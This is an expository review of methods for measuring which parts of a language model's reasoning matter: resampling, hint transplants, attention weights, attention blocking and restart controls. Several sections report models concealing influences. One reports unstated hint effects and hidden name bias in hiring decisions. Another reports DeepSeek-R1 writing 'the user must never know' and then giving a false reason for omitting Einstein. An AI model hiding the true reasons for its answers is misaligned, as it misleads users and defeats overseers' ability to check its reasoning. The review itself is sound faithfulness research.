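The gap in the blackmail scenario has two other possible explanations. First, a sentence sampled from the prefix can refer to what the model has just written. In one example the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the on-policy sentence was "However, that's speculative", a more specific objection than the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this". Second, on-policy edits are possible only where the model sometimes expresses doubt anyway, and it may be easier to change what it goes on to write at those points. Inserting both kinds of sentence at the same positions, and matching how specific they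 are, would separate these explanations. Macar and colleagues also tested sentences composed by an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities. These still had less effect than sampled sentences, so high probability alone doesn't seem to be enough to match their effect.

An edit's effect also depends on whether the reasoning after it expresses doubt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), adding "Wait" directly after an edit made models recover from it more often on logic problems, by a few percentage points for many types of edit. But longer passages from another source can have a large effect. Bachmann et al. (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found that the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning can be enough for a weaker model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Unlike a brief expression of doubt, a long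 passage can contain useful work that the weaker model would not have done.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

A prompt can influence a model's answer in ways the reasoning never mentions. If the prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model may choose B more often but give only other reasons. Macar and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning transmits this influence. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the same 14-billion-parameter model as *Thought Anchors*.

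They asked each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they selected one line of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its first sentence after the hint-free prompt and generated 100 continuations, then did the same with its first two sentences, and so on. Because this prompt doesn't contain the hint, any influence the hint still has must come through the transplanted sentences.

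As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the reasoning, the share of continuations with the hinted answer rose, usually gradually rather than at one decisive sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning" and suggest that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint, which fits this explanation.

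The share of continuations giving the hinted answer was expected to rise, because the selected reasoning always ends in that answer and nearly all continuations that include its last sentences must give it. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show a rise, perhaps an equally gradual one. Transplanting such reasoning as a control would show how much of the pattern comes from the hint. The result is informative because the influence was spread over many sentences. If the hint had worked through one false statement, the share would have jumped at that statement.

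*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* describes a similar experiment that placed the same reasoning in two smaller models. It reports that the influence carries over between model families, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on the model that wrote the text.

Macar and colleagues also looked for unstated influences in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to invite the candidate for an interview. Only the name changed between versions of a résumé, suggesting a Black or white man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's decision varied and generated 500 lines of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name. They drew one continuation from every sentence, rather than many from one text, and averaged over sentences with similar meanings.

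Even the most influential groups of sentences changed the share of interview invitations by only a few percentage points. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share by up to 7.5 points, possibly because it specified that this was not the final hiring decision. "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a rejection but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

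Grouping sentences by meaning can also hide differences in their effects. Macar and colleagues list remarks that a candidate is overqualified among the common reasons for rejection, and "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the share of invitations for one résumé by 2.7 points. But "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four other résumés. The difference may come from the context or from chance, and the average effect of a group doesn't show which.

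The language model rarely gave ethnicity or gender as a reason, but the names changed which sentences it wrote. In a statistical model comparing Black women with white men, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Because that figure comes from correlations between sentences and decisions, not from resampling, it could include the contribution of sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no", which reflect a decision more than they cause it.

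### Do models admit that an inserted hint changed their answer?

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared, and inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that it should leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a "plausible" one gave a milder reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

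The experiment used 100 answers per question, model and condition. The table shows how often the list included the expected item and how often the model admitted the inserted reason.

| Model | Item included: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Reason admitted: extreme | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
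| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

These effects are far larger than those of the off-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario, even though the models would also have been very unlikely to write the extreme hints themselves. The effects are probably larger because the hints state what the final answer should leave out, while a sentence like "But I'm not sure" lets the model continue as before. The results show that models follow a clear instruction in their own reasoning, but not that an ordinary sentence has as much influence.

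The rates of admission are harder to interpret because Hao and colleagues report follow-up answers for all 30,000 lists with an inserted hint, which would include lists that still contained the item. A model that did mention Einstein has no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in only 56.4% of cases with a plausible hint. If all its admissions came from those cases, the rate among them would be about 63% instead of 35.3%. For extreme hints, the same correction raises its rate only to about 7%, which is still low.

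A model can admit the reason only if it still has access to its earlier reasoning, which some chat software removes before the next turn. Qwen3-235B's rate of 70.9% would be hard to explain if its reasoning had been removed. We can't tell from Qwen3-8B's low rates alone whether the model concealed the hint or no longer had it in its prefix.

In some published examples, the model clearly had access to the inserted hostility. When asked about Einstein, DeepSeek-R1 referred to the hostility in its reasoning, wrote that "the user must never know", and then gave an academic explanation about the dates of Einstein's work. The system prompt in these examples described the model's reasoning as private and said the user couldn't see it without permission. This may have encouraged the model to hide the reason, so the examples don't show how often it would do so without that instruction.

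The position of the hint also mattered. In a single case study, Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 a question about American presidents and placed the same hint against Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt, or the model's own reasoning. The model left Lincoln out each time. It explained that the user had asked for this when the hint was in the user's message, but gave historical criteria as the reason in the other two cases.

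## What does a change in attention weights show?

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the answer, but not how the model used that sentence when generating later tokens. Attention weights might show this. If they differ between two runs, a head drew on earlier tokens in different proportions, but the weights alone can't show whether that affected the text.

### Comparing two rows of weights

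For each token, an attention head has a row of weights, one for each token up to that position. A fair comparison uses the row from the same layer, head and position in both runs, and matches each earlier token with its counterpart. Total variation can measure the distance between the rows, and it equals the share of attention that moved. KL divergence is less suitable because very small weights can round to zero.

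Suppose a researcher replaces "seven" with "eight" in "Three plus four is seven, which is" and re-scores both versions. The changed word is token 5, so under the causal mask the rows of tokens 1 to 4 must be the same in both runs, in every head, apart from rounding. If these rows differ by more than they do between two replays of the same text, the runs probably had different tokens, position numbers or masks, and the researcher should find the mistake before looking at later rows.

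It helps to divide each row after the changed token into the weight on the shared prefix, on the changed token and on the text after it. Suppose a head at the second "is" gave these parts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If "eight" matches the query less well than "seven", so that its softmax term is half as large, and nothing else changes, the new weights are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The total variation is 0.17. The query matches the prefix exactly as well as before, so attention to the prefix has risen by almost half only because the weights have to sum to one.

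The ratio between the weights on two prefix tokens, *i* and *j*, doesn't have this problem. For a later token at position *s*,

$$\frac{\alpha_{s,i}}{\alpha_{s,j}}=\exp\left(\frac{q_s\cdot(k_i-k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The keys of the prefix tokens are the same in both runs, so this ratio can change only if the replacement changes the query at "is". In the first layer, the query depends only on the token "is" and its position, so the ratio stays the same. In higher layers, the ratio can change because lower layers may have brought information about "eight" into the vector at "is".

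These comparisons are easiest when the replacement has the same number of tokens as the original. Otherwise every later token moves to a new position, which can itself change the weights. The text after the replacement should also be the same in both runs. If the model continues freely, position 8 may hold a different word in each run, and the alignment rule for next-token distributions applies to attention too. The researcher can still compare the total weight on the prefix, but a difference may then come from the different continuations.

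Summaries of attention weights can hide changes or create false ones. PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* averages the weights over heads by default. If one head moves from 0.9/0.1 to 0.1/0.9 and another does the opposite, the average stays at 0.5/0.5. Esmaeili's TokenScope shows each head separately and calculates a token's "attention mass" from the attention it receives from all later tokens. But the published formula divides by the text's length minus one instead of by the number of later tokens. In a ten-token text where every token gets a weight of 0.2 from each later one, token 2 would score 0.18 and token 9 only 0.02. The scores can therefore be compared at the same position in two texts of equal length, but not between different positions.

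### Requesting the weights can change the run

Fast attention kernels work through the text in small blocks and store only each head's output, not the weights, because the full set of weights is enormous. The 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 1,920 heads. For a solution of average length, the weights would be 34 billion numbers, or 68 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

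Requesting attention weights may change which kernel computes the attention. PyTorch's fast attention function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, returns only the output. According to its documentation, that output may differ depending on the kernel, which PyTorch normally selects automatically. PyTorch's older attention module can return weights, but users have to turn that option off to get the optimised version. According to Hugging Face's *GPU* guide, requesting weights from a model that uses the fast function produces a warning, and the software switches to a slower "eager" implementation.

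If the researcher requests weights in only one of two runs, the comparison mixes the effect of the edit with that of the kernel. Requesting them during generation can also change the text when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. It is safer to generate with the usual kernel, save the token IDs, and re-score both texts with the eager implementation. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains how to choose an implementation when loading a model and how to switch later. The weights then come from the eager pass, not the original run, so the researcher should also compare the logits of the two passes.

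Another option is to calculate the weights from the model's internal vectors. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recomputed only the weights they needed, which took less than half as long as running the model over the text once.

Experiments that block attention to particular tokens can also go wrong because each implementation takes a different kind of mask. The eager version adds the mask to the scores before the softmax, so 0 keeps a token and minus infinity removes it. A mask that uses 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove", as other masks do, removes nothing. Hugging Face also warns that a custom attention function without a matching mask function can lose the causal mask without an error message. In a re-scored text, the check on rows before the changed token would catch both mistakes, because either would let earlier tokens attend to the replacement.

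### Different weights can give the same output

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so the effect of changing a weight depends on the values. Suppose a head attends to two tokens that both have the value (3, 1). Its output is (3, 1) whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The total variation distance between these two rows of weights is 0.8, but the change doesn't affect later layers through this head's output.

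The output can also change while the weights stay the same. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and values of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the output is (1, 1). If replacing the second token changes its value to (0, 6) but not its match with the query, the output becomes (1, 3).

For two runs with matching positions, the change in a head's output has two parts:

$$o'-o=\sum_i(\alpha'_i-\alpha_i)\,v_i+\sum_i\alpha'_i\,(v'_i-v_i)$$

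The first sum is the effect of moving attention, and the second is the effect of changed values. Prefix tokens contribute nothing to the second sum, since their values are the same in both runs. A researcher who has saved the values can calculate both sums and learn more than by comparing weights alone. A large change in one head's output may still not affect the text, because later layers may not use it or other heads may compensate.

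Low attention to a token also doesn't show that the token had little influence. When the model processes the comma after "seven", it can use information from "seven" and store the result in the comma's keys and values. A later head that attends to the comma then receives information about "seven" without giving "seven" any weight.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out, and found no consistent correlation. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly unchanged. They often found such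 weights. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to say that the original weights explain it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. A prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding alternative weights doesn't prove that the original ones played no part. A properly trained model might also never produce the alternative weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained models to make similar predictions with different attention. This worked for classifying texts, but not for answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another, so how much the weights can vary seems to depend on the task.

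Experiments can test whether attention predicts what happens when a piece of text is removed. For someone replaying a language model, this matters more than whether attention counts as an explanation.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe that some attention heads are much more informative than others. In one of their examples, a model reads a report on an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances the model lists in its answer. Two others attend to apparently unrelated words, and the average over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

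Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a piece of text *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here *A* is the average attention from the response's tokens to that piece in head *h* of layer *ℓ*, and *θ* is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues mask each earlier token with a probability of one half, measure how likely the original response still is, and repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict these effects.

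Suppose a model has only two heads. Head A gives one sentence a weight of 0.5 and another 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The second sentence has the higher average weight, 0.4 to 0.3. If the masking experiments show that only head A's attention predicts the effect of masking, AT2 gives head B a coefficient of zero and ranks the first sentence higher.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 new examples from each of several datasets. They removed the five pieces with the highest scores, and they also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than average attention and than gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. It did about as well as methods that run at least 32 masking experiments for every new text. Average attention did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 also worked for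 finding which parts of a reasoning model's reasoning influenced its final response.

Finding the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, so AT2 saves computation over a method that uses 32 runs per text only after about 2,000 texts. But training on a general dataset gave similar results to training on the task itself, so researchers studying the same model could share coefficients.

This is good evidence that attention contains information about a text's influence, although a plain average can fail to extract it. Influence here means how masking the text changes the probability of one fixed response. AT2 doesn't predict what the model would have written instead, so it can't replace resampling for a researcher studying final answers.

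### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also used attention to look for important sentences, but without training on the effects of masking. They looked for heads in which a few sentences receive much more attention than the rest:

1. For each head, average the weights between the tokens of every pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, leaving out the nearest few.
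3. Calculate the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values lie far from the others.
4. Average each head's kurtosis over the 20 solutions.

They call the heads with the highest values receiver heads, and mainly used the top 16. For the averages *r*<sub>*j*</sub> of *n* sentences, with mean *r̄*, kurtosis is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2\right)^2}$$

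The kurtosis is about 98 if one of 100 sentences receives all the attention, and 1 if 50 of them share it equally and the other 50 receive none.

The same heads tend to behave this way on different problems. Bogdan and colleagues calculated each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67. The standard formula for combining two halves gives a reliability of about 0.80 over all the problems. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

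Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work, and little to calculations. This partly matches the resampling results, in which plans and doubts had the largest effects on the answer but checks had low counterfactual importance. Later sentences may refer to a check often even when its result changes nothing.

A sentence's position also affects its score. Late in a solution, attention from each new sentence is spread over more earlier ones, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But attention is stronger to recent text, and a late sentence is never far from the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position accounts for their results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences. Comparing sentences at similar positions in different solutions would be a better test.

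To test whether the model needs receiver heads, researchers switched them off and had the model solve 32 problems, 16 times each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. With all heads working, accuracy was 64.1%.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

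Switching off 128 heads made no significant difference. With 512, the gap between the columns was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), so heads with high kurtosis seem to matter somewhat more than others. The comparison was conservative in one respect, because some late layers had so many receiver heads that the control group had to include a few of them. But we can conclude little from this result about the 16 heads in the main analysis, since the effect became clear only after Bogdan and colleagues switched off more than a quarter of the model's heads.

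In an informal follow-up on one problem, a researcher switched off only 20 receiver heads and measured the importance of sentences again. Planning sentences became more important and calculation sentences less important, whereas switching off 20 random heads made most sentence types less important. With only 12 continuations, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Receiver heads may not work the same way in every model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they were more common in late layers. That model's most attended sentences also received 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads as those in the base model, which hasn't had the reasoning training. Neither pattern appeared in the smaller Llama model.

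### Blocking attention to one sentence

To test whether later text depends on a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then re-scored the same text, calculating the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the block for each later token. They averaged the logarithm of this divergence over each later sentence. In the running example, a researcher would block attention to "seven" and measure how much the probability of "odd" changes.

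Blocking attention to a sentence is an intervention, so it can show that the model was using that sentence, which attention weights alone can't show. Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects through the sentences in between. However, blocking can include some of these indirect effects too. The sentences in between keep their wording, but the model processes them without access to the blocked sentence, so their keys and values change, which can affect later sentences. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher would have to block attention only from the later sentence and leave the states in between unchanged.

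Averaging logarithms also favours links with small effects spread across a whole sentence over those with a large effect on one word, such as a changed number. Suppose one of a sentence's ten tokens has a KL of 1 and the others have 0.0001. The average KL is about 0.1, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.00025. A sentence with a KL of 0.001 at every token would rank higher, although its average KL is only a hundredth as large. Errors in very small KL values also matter more on a logarithmic scale.

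In the solution about the number of bits in 66666, the strongest links between sentences seem to follow the argument. Sentence 12 (a suggestion to check for a leading zero) affects sentence 43 (the observation that the new result is 19 bits), which affects sentence 65 (the question of why the two results differ). Sentence 12 also affects sentence 66 (the suggestion that leading zeros don't count). The first calculation of 419,430, in sentence 32, is also linked to the decision to check it and the remark that it seems correct.

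These links are plausible, but Bogdan and colleagues picked them from about 2,700 possible pairs in one solution, and some peaks would probably look sensible by chance. Sentences 12 and 66 also share the words "leading zeros". When sentence 12 is blocked, the model can't copy those words from it, so the link may reflect repeated wording as much as reasoning. Replacing sentence 12 with a paraphrase that leaves out those words would help distinguish these explanations.

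Blocking attention to a sentence can be unnatural, like other edits to the internal state. The position numbers still include the blocked sentence, and later text may refer to it, but no later token can attend to it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they compared the results with resampling.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is good for

Bogdan and colleagues calculated rank correlations within each solution and averaged them over the 20 solutions. The last column converts each correlation into a rough estimate of how often the two measures would put two randomly chosen items in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate assumes that the ranks behave like those of two normally distributed variables.

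| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 56% |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 57% |
| Blocking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 62% |

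The resampling here measures a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer, so a correlation with attention doesn't show that the most attended sentences determine the answer.

The agreement is weak but consistent. Blocking and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of 20 solutions, and attention and resampling in 18. Chance would rarely produce such consistency, but a shared influence such as position could. The higher correlation for nearby sentences makes sense, because resampling can pick up fewer indirect effects when there is less text in between.

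Sampling error probably makes the agreement with resampling look weaker than it is. If half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.22. The measures should also differ somewhat, since blocking keeps the wording fixed and resampling doesn't. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial for these reasons. But the same reasons would apply even if one measure were poor, so low agreement can't confirm that each measure captures something real that the other misses.

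Correlations of this size support claims about averages, such as the claim that plans receive more attention than calculations and tend to have more influence on later text. They don't justify calling a particular sentence important because receiver heads attend to it. Measuring attention takes little compute, so it might still help a researcher choose which sentences to resample. Under the same rough assumption, the fifth of sentences with the most attention would contain about 30% of the most influential fifth, compared with 20% for a random choice. A researcher who resampled only those sentences would miss most of the influential ones.

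## Does a changed outcome show that the earlier text was needed?

Researchers usually limit the length of each continuation to save computation, and this limit alone can make later starting points look more successful. Suppose a full solution takes about 4,000 tokens and a continuation may have only 1,024. Continuations from token 16 would all fail because they run out of tokens, while those from token 3,072 could all succeed because little work remains. The success rate would rise in this way even if the model had the right approach from its first sentence, so the rise doesn't show that the model had a crucial idea between those two points.

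A model can be less accurate when its reasoning is cut short than when it doesn't reason at all. In *Broken Chains* (2026), limiting DeepSeek-V3.2 to half its usual number of tokens cut its reasoning short and left it with 17% accuracy, compared with 53% when it answered without reasoning.

### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes apparent breakthroughs of this kind. Ministral-3, a small reasoning model, seemed to reach the solution partway through several texts. When Bulut raised the limit on each continuation from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens.

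Bulut therefore added a restart control. The model also attempts the problem from the prompt alone, with as many tokens as the prefix and the continuation have together. For a prefix of *t* tokens and a limit of *B* tokens per continuation, the advantage of the prefix is

$$\mathrm{adv}(t)=\hat p(t;B)-\hat R(t+B)$$

where *p̂* is the share of continuations that solve the problem and *R̂* is the share of restarts that do. In the example, *t* is 3,072 and *B* is 1,024, so each restart gets 4,096 tokens. All four continuations succeed. If three of four restarts succeed too, the advantage is only 0.25, and the larger budget explains most of the rise from zero. If no restart succeeds, the advantage is 1, and the prefix contains something that a new attempt of the same length rarely finds.

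Bulut defines the budget-fit time as the first position from which at least three of four continuations succeed, provided that the next tested position also passes. The prefix-value time is the first such position where the advantage is also at least 0.5. Without restarts, a researcher can find only the budget-fit time and may mistake it for a breakthrough.

In a restart, the model also writes a prefix of *t* tokens and then has *B* tokens left, as in a continuation, unless it has already finished. So the restarts' success rate is roughly the average over all the prefixes of that length the model might write, and the advantage measures how much better this prefix is than the average one. VinePPO assigns credit to a single step in a similar way. If the model writes an equally good prefix every time, the advantage is zero, however much the reasoning in it helped. The restart control therefore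 tests whether success depended on this particular text, not whether it depended on reasoning.

### One case in 178

Bulut tested two small models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, on 89 problems of intermediate difficulty from the MATH benchmark, for 178 cases in total. Each model wrote one solution to each problem. Bulut cut that solution at positions between 16 and 8,192 tokens and had the model continue four times from each cut. The restarts had 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, with four attempts at each value, and Bulut interpolated between these values. Bulut set the classification rules before obtaining the results they applied to.

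| Class | What happened | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Continuations succeeded from the first 16 tokens | 17 | 26 |
| Budget-limited | Restarts with 4,096 tokens succeeded | 33 | 4 |
| Prefix-limited | The advantage reached 0.5, and restarts with 4,096 tokens fell short | 0 | 1 |
| No crossing | Continuations began to succeed partway, but the advantage stayed below 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
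| Terminal | Continuations succeeded only from the last tested position | 8 | 0 |
| Unsolved | The model never succeeded reliably | 29 | 55 |

The single prefix-limited case had an advantage of 0.75 at token 896. The rate of one in 178 understates how common such cases are, because 84 cases were unsolved and 43 were instant, so only the other 51 could have shown a breakthrough partway. Two others among these 51 also reached an advantage of 0.5, but Bulut counted them as budget-limited because restarts with 4,096 tokens solved the problem. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the number of cases with an advantage from three to seven.

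A larger token budget helped Ministral-3 much more than Gemma-4. In the largest group of problems, excluding the instant cases, the share that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 19%, 45% and then 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4's share stayed between 10% and 12%. A short limit on continuations would therefore produce many false breakthroughs for Ministral-3 but few for Gemma-4.

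### Why continuing still beat restarting

In 13 of Ministral-3's solutions, continuations succeeded reliably only from the last tested position. For nine of these, Bulut compared continuing with restarting at exactly the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine, by a median of 0.31. In the other four, the restarts had slightly too few tokens for an exact match, and continuing did better in two and tied in two.

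This is consistent with finding only one prefix-limited case, because a prefix can save computation without making an otherwise unreachable answer possible. Suppose continuing from token 4,096 succeeds 80% of the time with a total of 5,120 tokens. Restarts succeed 50% of the time with the same total and 80% with 8,192 tokens. The prefix then saves about 3,000 tokens, but the model can reach the same success rate without it. Most of the 13 cases fit this pattern. The longest restarts reached a success rate of 75% in 11 of them and matched the continuations' success rate in nine.

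The classification rules are also part of the reason. A case counts as prefix-limited only if a later position confirms the result. These 13 had no such position, so they couldn't have qualified even with a large advantage.

Nine wins out of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because Bulut had selected these prefixes for their success, and each had led to a correct answer in at least six of eight continuations. The restarts average over good and bad prefixes, so prefixes chosen for being good should usually beat them. The advantage should be close to zero when averaged over unselected prefixes.

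The individual estimates are also rough. If the true success rate is 50%, there is a 31% chance that at least three of four attempts will succeed. At 148 positions with mixed results, Bulut raised the number of attempts to eight, but 55 of these positions still had between three and five successes. With so few attempts, sampling error alone could have produced the one prefix-limited case. Both models were small and compressed to 4 bits, and all the problems were mathematical. Larger reasoning models may reach ideas that restarting rarely produces.

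Making a model answer immediately is the extreme case of a tight budget, since it leaves no tokens for further work. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. Models often switched to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, so the model didn't need most of the text after the switch. This doesn't show that it needed the particular text before the switch, because a restart might have reached the same answer through different steps.

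### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Replays take a lot of computation, so researchers often ask another language model to read the reasoning and judge which steps were important. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. In one geometry solution, the model twice suspected an error, in two sentences that look equally important. When it wondered about the problem set-up, its chance of reaching its eventual answer didn't change. When it later questioned the coordinates of point A, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

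To measure importance, they generated 50 continuations after each step and calculated how much the step changed the share that reached the original final answer. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed this share by more than 0.1. For Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

The judges had to rank steps by importance. A score of 1 means all consequential steps came first, and a random order scores about 0.02. A second set of continuations can't reproduce the labels perfectly, so Du, Hoyle and colleagues used half of the continuations to predict the labels derived from the other half. This gave a realistic upper limit of about 0.6. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a ninth of that limit.

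Training helped mainly with incorrect solutions. Trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on these, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on correct solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect solutions and 8% to 16% in correct ones. Incorrect solutions may be easier because the outcome often changes at the step where the model states its final answer, and that step is easy to spot.

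A step can be necessary without being consequential. Du, Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that a step doesn't count as consequential if the model would reliably have supplied it anyway, even if a wrong value there would make the answer wrong.

This distinction undermines one of the paper's conclusions. The share of responses likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61% with reasoning mode on. Du, Hoyle and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began its response. But the continuations from the first step included all the reasoning that followed, so a high success rate there shows that the model would probably succeed by reasoning, not that it had already found the answer.

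A similar caution applies to their test with hints. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether people had behaved wrongly in 100 everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. The hint made the outcome predictable from the start, so later steps had little chance of changing it.

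### Removing one document from an agent's search

Another way to avoid replays is to judge a piece of text by what it contains. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, compared such judgments with the effect of removing the text. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. One question asked which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage doesn't answer the question on its own, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

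Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 1,000 questions, removed each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point with greedy decoding. A document's score is the sum of three changes, each rescaled from 0 to 1: how much worse the final answer became, how much worse the next search became, and how many more searches the agent needed. A document with no effect scores 1.4. They also judged the documents without a replay, by giving a separate reader the question and one document and measuring how much its answer improved.

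Across 23,322 removals, a document's usefulness to the reader and its usefulness to the agent had a correlation of −0.026. In 35.7% of cases, removing the document made the agent do worse even though the document didn't help the reader. The paper calls these documents bridge evidence and concludes that a document's usefulness on its own doesn't predict its usefulness to an agent.

The Hawaii example is convincing, but the overall figures are much less so. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report any replays with all the documents left in place, so we can't tell how often the output would change anyway. Such replays are needed even with greedy decoding, since re-feeding alone changed many of Lorup's greedy runs. Removing any document, even an irrelevant one, also changes the prompt and can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

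The averages suggest that such arbitrary changes are common. If the agent needed a third of its documents, removing one should have made its answers noticeably worse on average. Instead, its answers improved by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its next searches improved by 0.05. The only sign of harm was that the agent needed 0.13 more searches on average. Any score above 1.4 counted as harm, however small the change.

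Noise would also explain why the correlation was close to zero, because a measure that is mostly noise barely correlates with anything. The reader's scores hardly varied either, since only 3.3% of documents improved its answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that, with so few helpful documents, two unrelated measures would produce 35.6% bridge evidence, almost exactly what they found. They repeated the comparison with search-engine scores in place of the reader's and again found almost no correlation, but they used the same replay scores, so noise in those scores could explain this result too.

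Their other main result doesn't depend on the replays. Names that helped to distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the idea that documents help by supplying names to search for. But their count can include names that were already in the question, which the agent might have searched for anyway. Replaying the search with only the name removed would be a better test.

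### Predicting importance from activations

A probe on the model's activations (its internal vectors) might identify important steps without any replays. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, an ICML 2026 conference paper, reports that small probes can predict the importance that resampling assigns to each sentence. Using such probes would avoid generating hundreds of continuations per prompt. The paper also presents the probes' success as a sign that the importance scores reflect something in the model's computation rather than an artifact of the measurement.

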